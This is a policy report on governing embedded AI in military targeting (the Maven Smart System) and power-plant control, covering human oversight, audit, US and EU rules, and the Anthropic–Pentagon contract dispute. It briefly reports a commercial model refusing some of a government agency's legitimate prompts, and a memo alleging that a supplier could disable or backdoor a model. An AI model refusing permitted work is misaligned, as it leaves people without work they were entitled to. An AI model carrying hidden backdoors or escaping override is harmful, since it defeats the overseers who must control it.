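# Governing AI in Defence and Industrial Decision Systems: Human Oversight, Audit and Accountability

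## What it means to embed AI in a critical decision system

Armed forces and industrial operators now place AI models inside the software that people use to choose targets or run power plants. Such a model is called an embedded AI component because it is one part of a larger decision system, with defined inputs, outputs and permissions. Most of these systems are decision-support systems, which find, rank or recommend options and leave the decision to a person. They are difficult to govern because a person must stay responsible for a decision when part of the reasoning behind it came from a machine that can be wrong.

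An embedded AI component takes data from sensors and databases, and its output feeds another part of the system, such as a map layer, a queue of targets or an operator's control screen. A chatbot's answer, by contrast, has no further effect unless the person who asked acts on it. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six functions that define an AI-enabled military decision-support system. The software ingests many kinds of data into one knowledge base, generates information suited to each user's role, and lets users build their own displays. It also automates steps in carrying out a decision, shares the knowledge base with other staffs, and exchanges data directly with existing systems without retyping. A chatbot on its own does little on that list beyond generating information. Automation and direct interfaces matter most for governance because they can pass on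 an error without anyone copying it.

An embedded component also differs from a stand-alone weapon. Since the 1980s the US military has fielded the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems, whose rule-based software engages incoming missiles automatically once operators switch that mode on. Each system is built for one job and handles the sensing, deciding and firing itself. By contrast, a model that labels vehicles in satellite images has no physical effect by itself. Whether a mislabelled truck gets hit also depends on the sensor, the software that ranks the options, the analyst, the approving officer and the crew, so responsibility for the outcome is spread across the whole chain. Responsibility is also shared in industry, where CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, advise plant owners to agree roles and responsibilities with the AI manufacturer, the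 equipment supplier and any firm that integrates the two.

### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

The best-documented military example began in 2017, when Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up a team, Project Maven, to bring machine learning into operations and put Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, in charge. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) recounts what followed. The team started with drone video, which analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching. Maven's engineers expected that models could sift the footage and alert analysts to objects of interest. In testimony to Congress, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer called that hypothesis "correct but insufficient" (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). The models could find objects, but the analysts receiving the alerts still worked across eight disconnected screens and many PowerPoint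 slides. Engineers then embedded with the units, studied how they worked and built tools to fit.

Google, an early partner in Maven, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that "Maven" is still the name of the wider programme. The Maven Smart System (MSS) is the software platform, which combines Maven's recognition models with many other feeds. The 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army formation that deploys at short notice, refined MSS through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Its first experiment, in August 2020, did not go especially well, but by 2022 the platform was central to the corps's targeting.

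Probasco found that a cell of roughly 20 people using MSS could match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff behind it. That is a large gain in efficiency, but the comparison is between an exercise and a war, and it does not cover how often either cell picked the wrong target. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven's AI targeting had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A rise in deaths after the software arrived does not by itself show that the software caused it, but it does leave the advocates' claim of better accuracy unsupported.

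The Maven Smart System (MSS) has grown quickly. US Central Command's installation drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. MSS had about 20,000 users in May 2025 and 50,000 in January 2026. By September, during the war in Iran, it had more than 100,000, a Pentagon official told a conference (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened the platform to all its commands, and officials put the platform's volume of text at about 6 million pages a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

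On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make MSS a "program of record" by the end of September. That status, the most permanent the Pentagon offers, gives a programme its own line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan. In August, however, an official said the department was still evaluating "programmatic options", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026).

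Making the platform permanent may also change its purpose. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior defence official distinguished a platform that supplies an intelligence picture from one that serves command and control (C2), the means by which commanders direct forces. The official said the first produces possible targets for people to review, while the second could run the targeting itself. The same model could be used in both, but each use would need different rules.

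### One detection in a targeting cell

The first running example, a composite, follows a single detection through a cell that uses MSS. The early steps come from the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, in which a targeting officer describes the corps's practice around mid-2023. The later steps come mostly from the Pentagon's public demonstrations, as CSIS describes them.

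1. A satellite passes over and takes an optical or radar image. A computer-vision model searches the image for the classes of object it has learned, such as missile launchers, radars and towed guns, and labels one patch of it "launcher". Users see the object inside a yellow box.
2. MSS publishes the detection to the whole staff in real time. Imagery analysts accept or reject it, and their verdicts also help developers improve the model.
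3. The staff check the detection against guidance that the commander has already approved: a list of the targets most worth attacking, standards for selecting a target, and a matrix for how to attack each kind.
4. The detection enters a queue called Target Workbench. A recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft, guns or missiles that could strike it, and a user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
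5. A person with the authority to do so approves the strike. MSS passes the order to the Army's artillery fire-control software, or sends the target's position over a data link to an air operations centre.
6. Sensors look at the site again. Analysts assess the damage, and MSS can store the assessment.

Each kind of model does a different job and can fail in a different way. The vision model adds detections to the queue. An analyst can reject a false detection, but a launcher that the model missed has no yellow box, so someone has to find it by other means. The recommendation algorithm then takes the target as given, so it can produce a sensible ranking of weapons for a target that was mislabelled.

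Large language models, which work with text, have a less narrowly defined role. CSIS reports that they appear to let analysts question the data in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. They also work through documents and help staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies. Anthropic's Claude supplied these functions into 2026, when the company and the Pentagon fell out over the company's terms of use. An unnamed official credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. This is one insider's estimate, and it covers only speed. A summary of thousands of detections is probably harder to check than one box on an image, because the analyst would have to go back through the detections to know whether the pattern is real.

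### A boiler setting in a control room

The second running example is a hypothetical power station that burns fuel in a boiler to make steam for a turbine. A predictive model reads fuel flow, air flow, steam temperature and the oxygen left in the exhaust gas, and every few minutes it proposes new settings to the operator. At one point, it suggests cutting the oxygen in the exhaust from 3.5 to 3.0 per cent by feeding the fire less air. This would save fuel because less heat would escape up the chimney, but too little air leaves fuel unburnt and produces carbon monoxide.

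The operator compares the proposal with other instruments and accepts or dismisses it. If the operator accepts it, the ordinary control system adjusts the fans and dampers. A separate safety instrumented system shuts down the burners if a limit is passed, regardless of the model's proposal. These systems are operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA and ASD's ACSC list making recommendations to operators as one use of AI in site-wide supervision. They note that plants typically use predictive models in their operational layers and language models in the business networks above.

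In both examples, a system turns sensor data into a recommendation, and a person decides before equipment moves. The examples differ in what that person learns afterwards. A boiler operator can watch the steam temperature and exhaust gas respond within minutes, whereas a targeting cell sees the wreckage but may never find out who was in the vehicle.

### In the loop and on the loop

A human-in-the-loop system acts only after a person approves the action. A human-on-the-loop system acts unless a supervising person stops it, so it goes ahead if that person does nothing.

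The 2020 exercise was a clear example of a human in the loop. According to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), the software identified a decommissioned tank in satellite images, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher only after soldiers confirmed the choice. Admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

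That assurance can hold even when the human role is very small. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Palantir representatives described to Rozouvan a case in which the platform sends a message straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer and the pilot confirms the engagement simply by releasing the missile. The pilot is still in the loop, but may not have seen anything that would justify a refusal.

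The same cell can have humans in the loop and humans on the loop, because the terms apply to a function and not to a whole platform. In the 18th Airborne Corps, detections appear on everyone's map and analysts then reject the bad ones, so the analysts are on the loop for labelling even though an officer is in the loop for the strike. In a hypothetical cell with an officer on the loop for strikes, MSS would send each accepted target to a firing unit after, say, sixty seconds unless the officer cancelled it.

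In the power plant, an operator who must accept each setting the model proposes is in the loop. The operator is on the loop if the model writes settings directly to the control system, within fixed limits, while the operator watches and can switch to manual. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to limit on-the-loop arrangements because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

### Oversight, auditability and accountability

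A person's approval does not by itself guarantee oversight, auditability or accountability. Oversight exists when someone can understand what the component is doing and intervene in time. Auditability exists when an investigator can later reconstruct the decision. Accountability exists when an identifiable person or organisation must answer for the result. An arrangement can have any one of these without the other two.

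If the boiler operator notices that an oxygen sensor is reading high and dismisses the model's proposal, oversight has worked. But if the plant records only the final settings, nobody can tell later which came from the model and which from the operator. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging the model's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity distinct from any human user's. The plant also lacks accountability, however good its operator, if no contract or job description assigns responsibility for acting on a bad proposal.

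Conversely, a system can keep a complete record of a process that nobody could have stopped. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) said that Maven would begin sending commanders intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated", with "no human hands" producing or distributing it, as Tom's Hardware reported. If the agency logged every image, model version and message, an investigator could replay the whole chain, but no analyst would have had a chance to catch a false report before a commander read it. The log also wouldn't establish who was accountable for that report. For several years the NGA produced Maven's vision models while the Pentagon's digital and AI office paid for the MSS licences and managed the text functions, so even within the government, either body could be held accountable.

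Accountability can also exist without oversight or audit. A commander may have to answer for a strike that a subordinate approved on a screen showing only a location and a button, with no record kept. A plant owner may have to pay for a boiler explosion when the operator had just as little information and no record was kept. CISA and ASD's ACSC write that "humans are responsible for functional safety", but an operator also needs the information and time to carry out that duty.

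Feinberg promised in a memo that the new status would "create clear lines of accountability for performance, oversight, and management", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). A programme director can answer for whether the platform works, but a budget line does not settle who answers when the model mislabels a truck, an analyst accepts the label and an officer gives approval.

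## Deciding which functions AI may perform and which rules apply

The rules for an embedded AI component depend on what it does, so governing it starts with classifying its function. In the Maven Smart System (MSS), labelling an object, ranking weapons and sending an order can fall under different rules, and some functions are subject to very few.

### Sorting the function

The first step is to classify each AI component by what happens to its output. A component may inform a person, as when it labels an object in an image, or recommend an action. It may also act by itself within limits that people have set, or select and engage targets, meaning that it chooses what to attack and the attack goes ahead. A component with several modes should be classified by its most independent mode, even if operators seldom use it.

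The next question is whether anyone can reverse the result. An operator can restore a boiler setting but cannot undo a missile strike. A label on a screen is easy to correct until someone fires because of it, so the assessment has to cover everything downstream that uses the output.

Finally, the time a person has to intervene should be compared with the time they need. If an analyst needs three minutes to check a detection against other images but the system fires after one, the analyst must decide whether to cancel before finishing the check. When the action is irreversible, a window that short calls for a narrower function or for testing strong enough to replace the check the analyst has no time to make.

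This procedure is useful because the main rules are based on the same distinctions, although no law prescribes it. US weapons policy depends mostly on who selects the target, while European law on infrastructure depends on whether a failure would endanger people.

### Directive 3000.09

The main US rule on autonomous weapons predates most of the AI now in use. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the Pentagon reissued it in January 2023. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without ...". A semi-autonomous system, roughly one with a human in the loop, is intended to engage only the individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator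 has selected. A weapon is still autonomous if an operator only supervises it and can call off an attack, which is roughly what having a human on the loop means.

Whether the directive treats a weapon as autonomous depends heavily on the meaning of "select". An operator may select a group, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, but a general class or model of tank does not count as a specific target group. This matters for AI because vision models recognise classes. If a commander sends a weapon to hit any launcher it finds in a valley, the commander has chosen only a class and a place. The directive treats the weapon as autonomous because it selects the target itself.

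Borderline cases are harder to classify. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the target the operator selected.

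A weapon's intended use also affects its classification. Anduril, a US weapons company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop. Its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each engagement, so in practice customers seem to run a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from its senior review if they have no mode in which they are *intended* to work autonomously. The same drone could therefore change category if someone rewrites its operating procedure.

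Both kinds of weapon must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may be true of current practice, but it is wrong about the directive, which contains a procedure for approving weapons that pick their own targets.

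The weapon must pass a senior review twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The first review requires approval from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon will finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will otherwise stop or request more input. They also examine the legal review, the test results, the training, and whether engineers can quickly reprogram the system when it behaves in unintended ways.

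Several kinds of weapon skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attack;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to equipment.

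The defensive exemptions cover only "materiel" targets, meaning objects. Air defences such as Patriot and Aegis therefore don't need a senior review to engage incoming missiles automatically, but a base-defence gun that selected human attackers by itself would. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment or targets change substantially. In an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review requirement.

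Outsiders cannot easily tell how often the review happens. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. After the 2023 revision, officials would not discuss which weapons had gone through the review or would do so, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress gets somewhat more information, because the fiscal 2025 defence act requires periodic reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* amended that requirement to address waivers and legal reviews.

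### Why targeting software mostly falls outside

The directive excludes systems that "are not weapon systems". MSS passes its orders to a separate launcher with its own crew, so on the usual reading it is out of scope.

Someone could argue that MSS and the launcher together make one weapon system, since the Pentagon's dictionary counts a weapon's related equipment as part of it. The combined system would still skip senior review because it would count as a semi-autonomous weapon. That definition allows software to cue possible targets to operators and to prioritise the ones they have selected, as long as an operator decides what to attack. But the combined system would have to meet the directive's requirements for realistic testing, operator training and understandable displays, which do not apply to decision-support software that falls outside the directive.

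CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close the gap by counting any agent, including software that directs munitions, as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It argues that the directive's test already concerns the human's role in targeting, so the system's physical form shouldn't matter. This seems right as a reading of the definition, but the proposal would cover software only once it could carry out an attack itself. If an officer had to give approval, MSS would not be covered, however strongly its rankings influenced that officer.

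Errors do enter at that earlier stage. NOTUS reports that US forces mistakenly struck an Iranian girls' school that their data labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. Outdated data is not in itself an AI failure, but a rule that starts with the weapon comes too late to prevent this kind of mistake, because even a perfectly reliable missile would have hit the school.

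### Are "appropriate levels" usefully flexible or too vague?

The human-judgment standard has no agreed definition, and US officials have defended that as deliberate. Just Security cites a 2016 statement by the US mission to the United Nations, which said that the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and its surroundings. Air defence best supports this view. A crew facing a salvo of missiles may have seconds to respond, and requiring a person to approve every intercept would cause deaths without protecting anybody. People instead exercise judgment earlier, when they decide where to place the battery, what it may shoot at and when to switch on its automatic mode. A strike on a parked launcher usually leaves more time for judgment, so a single fixed rule would suit one of these situations badly.

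Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 update, told NOTUS that his team wrote it to adapt to new technology. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said that any policy on AI may be outdated within six months. The directive's requirements on testing, training, displays and the limits of an engagement help define the standard.

Critics reply that nobody can fail an undefined standard. An officer who approves a strike after studying the images for ten minutes is exercising judgment, but so, arguably, is a pilot who releases a missile at a point on a screen. The Pentagon decides for itself which of these is appropriate, and it does not disclose what it has reviewed. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, worries that taking people out of the decision to kill would make it easier to go to war. Even Horowitz, who is relaxed about revising the directive, thinks Congress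 could usefully write the human role in the use of force into law.

The need for flexibility is a good reason to avoid setting one level for all weapons, but not to leave the level undefined for a particular weapon. For each system they approve, reviewers could state who decides, what that person must have seen and how long the decision may take. The directive does not require them to record this, and without that record an outsider would struggle to tell a considered judgment from a formality.

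### What NSPM-11 changed

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI across the military and intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rests on four pillars:

- Adoption: agencies must speed up their use of AI and remove unnecessary barriers to it.
- Adaptation: they should draw on commercial and open-source models from varied suppliers, and customise or build their own where those won't do.
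- Assurance: systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them. This pillar also limits suppliers' power to disable or alter a system.
- Accountability: agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for meeting these obligations.

The obligations listed under the accountability pillar concern civil liberties, chiefly those of Americans. The pillar makes nobody newly answerable for a model that mislabels a truck abroad, although existing military law and the chain of command still apply. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, called even the civil-liberties language "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

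The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor how a system runs and what results from it, and to "take corrective action as needed". It does not require the correction to come before the harm. The definition could be enough for a boiler, because operators see the effects in time to correct the setting, but it is a weak standard for targeting. A targeting cell could meet it by reviewing its strikes every evening and retraining its model, even if nobody could have stopped a particular strike.

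The memorandum's practical effect depends mostly on the policies it orders. Within 90 days (by 3 September 2026), the defence secretary was to issue an updated Directive 3000.09, which the department must then review every year. The same deadline applied to a classified annex, a plan for computing resources that includes an AI test range, and a policy on governing AI in national security systems. Within 120 days (by 3 October), officials were to update procurement, produce a joint strategy for AI risk and baseline security, and submit standard methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV).

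For MSS, the policy on national security systems probably matters more than the weapons directive. US law counts systems for the command and control of military forces as national security systems, so the policy can cover software that the directive doesn't. Under NSPM-11, the policy should follow the civilian government's AI rules "to the extent appropriate". Those rules require agencies to test high-impact AI before use, assess its effects and keep it under human oversight.

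The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised Directive 3000.09 by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that the Pentagon plans to have a new headquarters for drones and robotics partly operational by October 2027, but did not mention a new directive. Officials could have signed a revision without releasing it. Until a revision appears, the January 2023 version is the one to use, and anyone approving a weapon should ask the Pentagon's policy office whether that version is still in force.

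### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

The US Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to make the human-judgment standard more specific. Its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June 2026, includes a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI that both parties accepted. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the framework requires that human operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, and that fail-safe mechanisms let them take manual control. The system must also give its controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

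The draft would also write the directive's review process into law and add criteria for testing. It would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that systems work in realistic conditions against an adapting enemy. The administration had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, so it is doubtful that the office could do these checks.

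One provision covers more than weapons. NOTUS reports that the Senate version would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless it incorporates "appropriate levels of human judgment". Much of MSS is for planning, so the provision would bring targeting software under this standard for the first time. The standard would still be vague, however, because the draft does not specify what that judgment involves.

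O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly supplied part of the framework. Outside critics Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) argued in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that important gaps remained in the protection of civilians.

In December it was still undecided whether any of this would become law. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December that drew on its own draft and the bill the House passed on 22 July. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that both chambers released versions that day. The procurement and research titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) have no section heading that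 matches the Senate framework, though they include a pilot programme on data security for AI systems, autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels and a "test and evaluation repository". That repository belongs to the Pentagon's test-resource centre, and nothing in its heading suggests that it is the Senate's collection of AI incidents. The framework could still appear in a later title, and only the enacted text will show whether its duties are law.

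### Limits on nuclear launch

The Senate committee's draft contains one outright ban, on using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in June 2026 to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well, but the committee left that out.

A ban only on AI making the launch decision would still let AI shape what the decision-maker sees. Using a model that wrongly reported incoming missiles would not break the ban if a person then ordered the launch. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration went further and promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. A 2024 framework that accompanied National Security Memorandum 25 repeated the commitment by prohibiting the use of AI to remove that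 human. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. Other nuclear procedures may well preserve the requirement, but US policy on AI has lost its clearest statement of it.

### Britain, NATO and the November 2026 statements

Britain covers decision support more directly. Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024, applies to AI across defence and throughout a system's life. It therefore covers tools that are not themselves weapons, such as targeting aids and maintenance models. Each part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for its AI, and riskier projects need more senior approval. For weapons, Britain's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase as open to interpretation as the American one.

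NATO's principles are broader and carry less force. The allies agreed on six in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes appropriate human-machine interaction and the ability to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles matter for MSS because NATO bought its own version in 2025. But each ally has to turn them into national rules, and they include no procedure like the American senior review.

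Agreements between the United States and China are even less detailed. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, after President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that this agreement did not appear in any written statement. In its own account, quoted by Catherine Thorbecke in a December 2026 column, China called for AI to stay "always under human control".

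Control is the stronger of the two formulas. A person who presses "approve" on a queue of targets is involved, but control suggests that the person can understand and stop what is happening. Neither government has said how the other could check its compliance. For now the statements are useful as diplomacy, but they give an officer no operational guidance on how to configure a targeting cell.

### The EU AI Act and industrial plants

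The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is the most detailed law on industrial uses of AI. It exempts AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same image-recognition model to an army and to a port operator must still comply with the Act for the sale to the port operator.

The Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property. The Act's recitals give the monitoring of water pressure as an example and exclude components that serve only cybersecurity. A power station can therefore contain both high-risk AI and AI that the Act barely regulates. A system on the high-risk list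 can be exempt from the duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does only a narrow procedural task, but the supplier must document that conclusion.

High-risk systems must meet requirements for risk management, data quality, accuracy and logging. The supplier must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, avoid over-relying on it, override it and stop it. The plant owner must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. These duties are more specific than "appropriate levels of human judgment", though the amount of intervention they require also depends on risk and context.

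These duties do not apply yet. An amending law moved the start date for the high-risk systems the Act lists, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI that serves as a safety component in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. Either date can matter for boilers, since the product laws the Act refers to include EU law on pressure equipment. A system already in service on its start date generally comes under the duties only if its design later changes significantly, so an owner who installs a model in 2027 could run it for years without the duties applying.

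### Four functions classified

The targeting cell and the boiler provide examples of each kind of function. The third row is the hypothetical cell with the sixty-second timer, and the fourth is the boiler model when it writes its settings directly to the control system.

| Function | What it does | Can people reverse it? | Time to intervene | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision model labels an object "launcher" | Informs | Yes, until someone acts on it | Until the strike | National security AI policy; Directive 3000.09 does not usually apply |
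| Algorithm ranks weapons for a target | Recommends | Yes, until the strike | Until an officer approves | The same |
| MSS sends a target to a firing unit unless an officer cancels | Selects and engages | No | Sixty seconds | Directive 3000.09 with senior review, if MSS and the firing unit count as one weapon system |
| Boiler model changes the oxygen setting within fixed limits | Acts within limits | Usually | Minutes | Plant safety rules; EU AI Act high-risk duties if it is a safety component |

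The sixty-second timer is the hardest arrangement to classify. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target *for engagement*, so an analyst who only confirms that an object is a launcher hasn't selected a target. The system is therefore autonomous unless the analyst also has the authority to order an attack and knows that accepting the detection starts the timer. Defenders of the arrangement could argue that accepting the detection is enough to count as target selection, which would make the system semi-autonomous and exempt it from the senior review, but that reading ignores the words "for engagement". The defensive exemptions wouldn't apply, because this is an attack on a distant launcher and its crew.

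The boiler model is probably not a safety component as long as its purpose is to save fuel and the separate safety instrumented system still protects the burners. This holds whether the model proposes settings or writes them itself, although the operator has less chance to catch a bad setting when the model writes it. Even with no change to the software, the classification would change if the owner began to rely on the model to detect dangerous combustion, or removed a protection because the model seemed to make it redundant.

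## Agreeing with the supplier who controls the model and its uses

Law and policy determine which functions a component may perform, but the supplier of a commercial model may also have its own rules and keep the technical means to change the model or switch it off. The buyer therefore has to settle in the contract who may restrict the model's uses, who may change or disable it, what evidence the supplier must provide, and how the buyer can end the arrangement.

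### What the contract has to settle

Restrictions on use usually come in a usage policy, a list of things the customer promises not to do with the model. The main alternative is "any lawful use", under which the law is the only limit. A usage policy draws on the supplier's knowledge of where its model fails, but the buyer depends on how the supplier interprets it. "Any lawful use" is easier for a commander to apply, but it allows lawful tasks that the model may perform badly. A contract can also list the permitted functions and require both sides to agree on additions. This works well for a boiler model, which does one job, but less well for a language model that staff put to new uses every week.

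Deleting the usage policy does not remove every restriction, because suppliers also train models to refuse some requests. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude in 2025, and it refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners then arranged access that suited the agency's work. A buyer that cares about refusals should specify how the model must behave as well as what the customer may do with it.

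Who can change or disable a model depends largely on where it runs. A supplier that hosts the model can fix a fault for every customer within hours, but it can also alter the model's behaviour overnight or cut off access. A buyer that holds a fixed copy on its own network avoids both risks, but it must install every repair itself, and its copy falls behind newer models.

The evidence the supplier provides should include its test results, the failures it knows about and the exact version it delivered. The buyer's own tests find only the failures someone thought to look for. Suppliers have reasonable grounds for withholding some of this, since a list of known weaknesses would also help an attacker. Disclosing it to a named evaluation team under a duty of confidence addresses most of that concern.

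To leave a supplier, a buyer needs a notice period, help with the move, and rights to whatever it has built around the model. A long notice period keeps the work going but also keeps a distrusted supplier inside the system. Ownership can be just as contentious. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* dates tensions between the Pentagon and AI developers over intellectual property and scope of use to the last quarter of 2025.

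### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over these terms. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through partner companies' platforms. In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI signed contracts with the same ceiling, according to The Intercept (2026), which sued for the documents. Each company was to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

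Anthropic's usage policy for defence customers was looser than its commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not regard these limits as a security problem at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force, after vetting the company for 18 months.

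In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. The company dropped most but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every Pentagon contract for AI services. His memorandum, quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, required the contracts to include "any lawful use" language within 180 days, or by early July. It also directed the department to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

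Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

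Amodei refused. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence. US procurement law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions had attributed the threat to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

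Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the justification in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also wrote that the company had demanded a role in approving operational decisions. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

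The memo's technical claims were poorly supported. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a deployed Claude model, or see what the Pentagon typed into it. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new version before it enters service. Michael later explained that his reference to an approval role concerned a meeting on 4 December 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two restrictions.

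### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it due process and exceeded the procurement statute. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but found that the measures that went beyond that choice were illegal.

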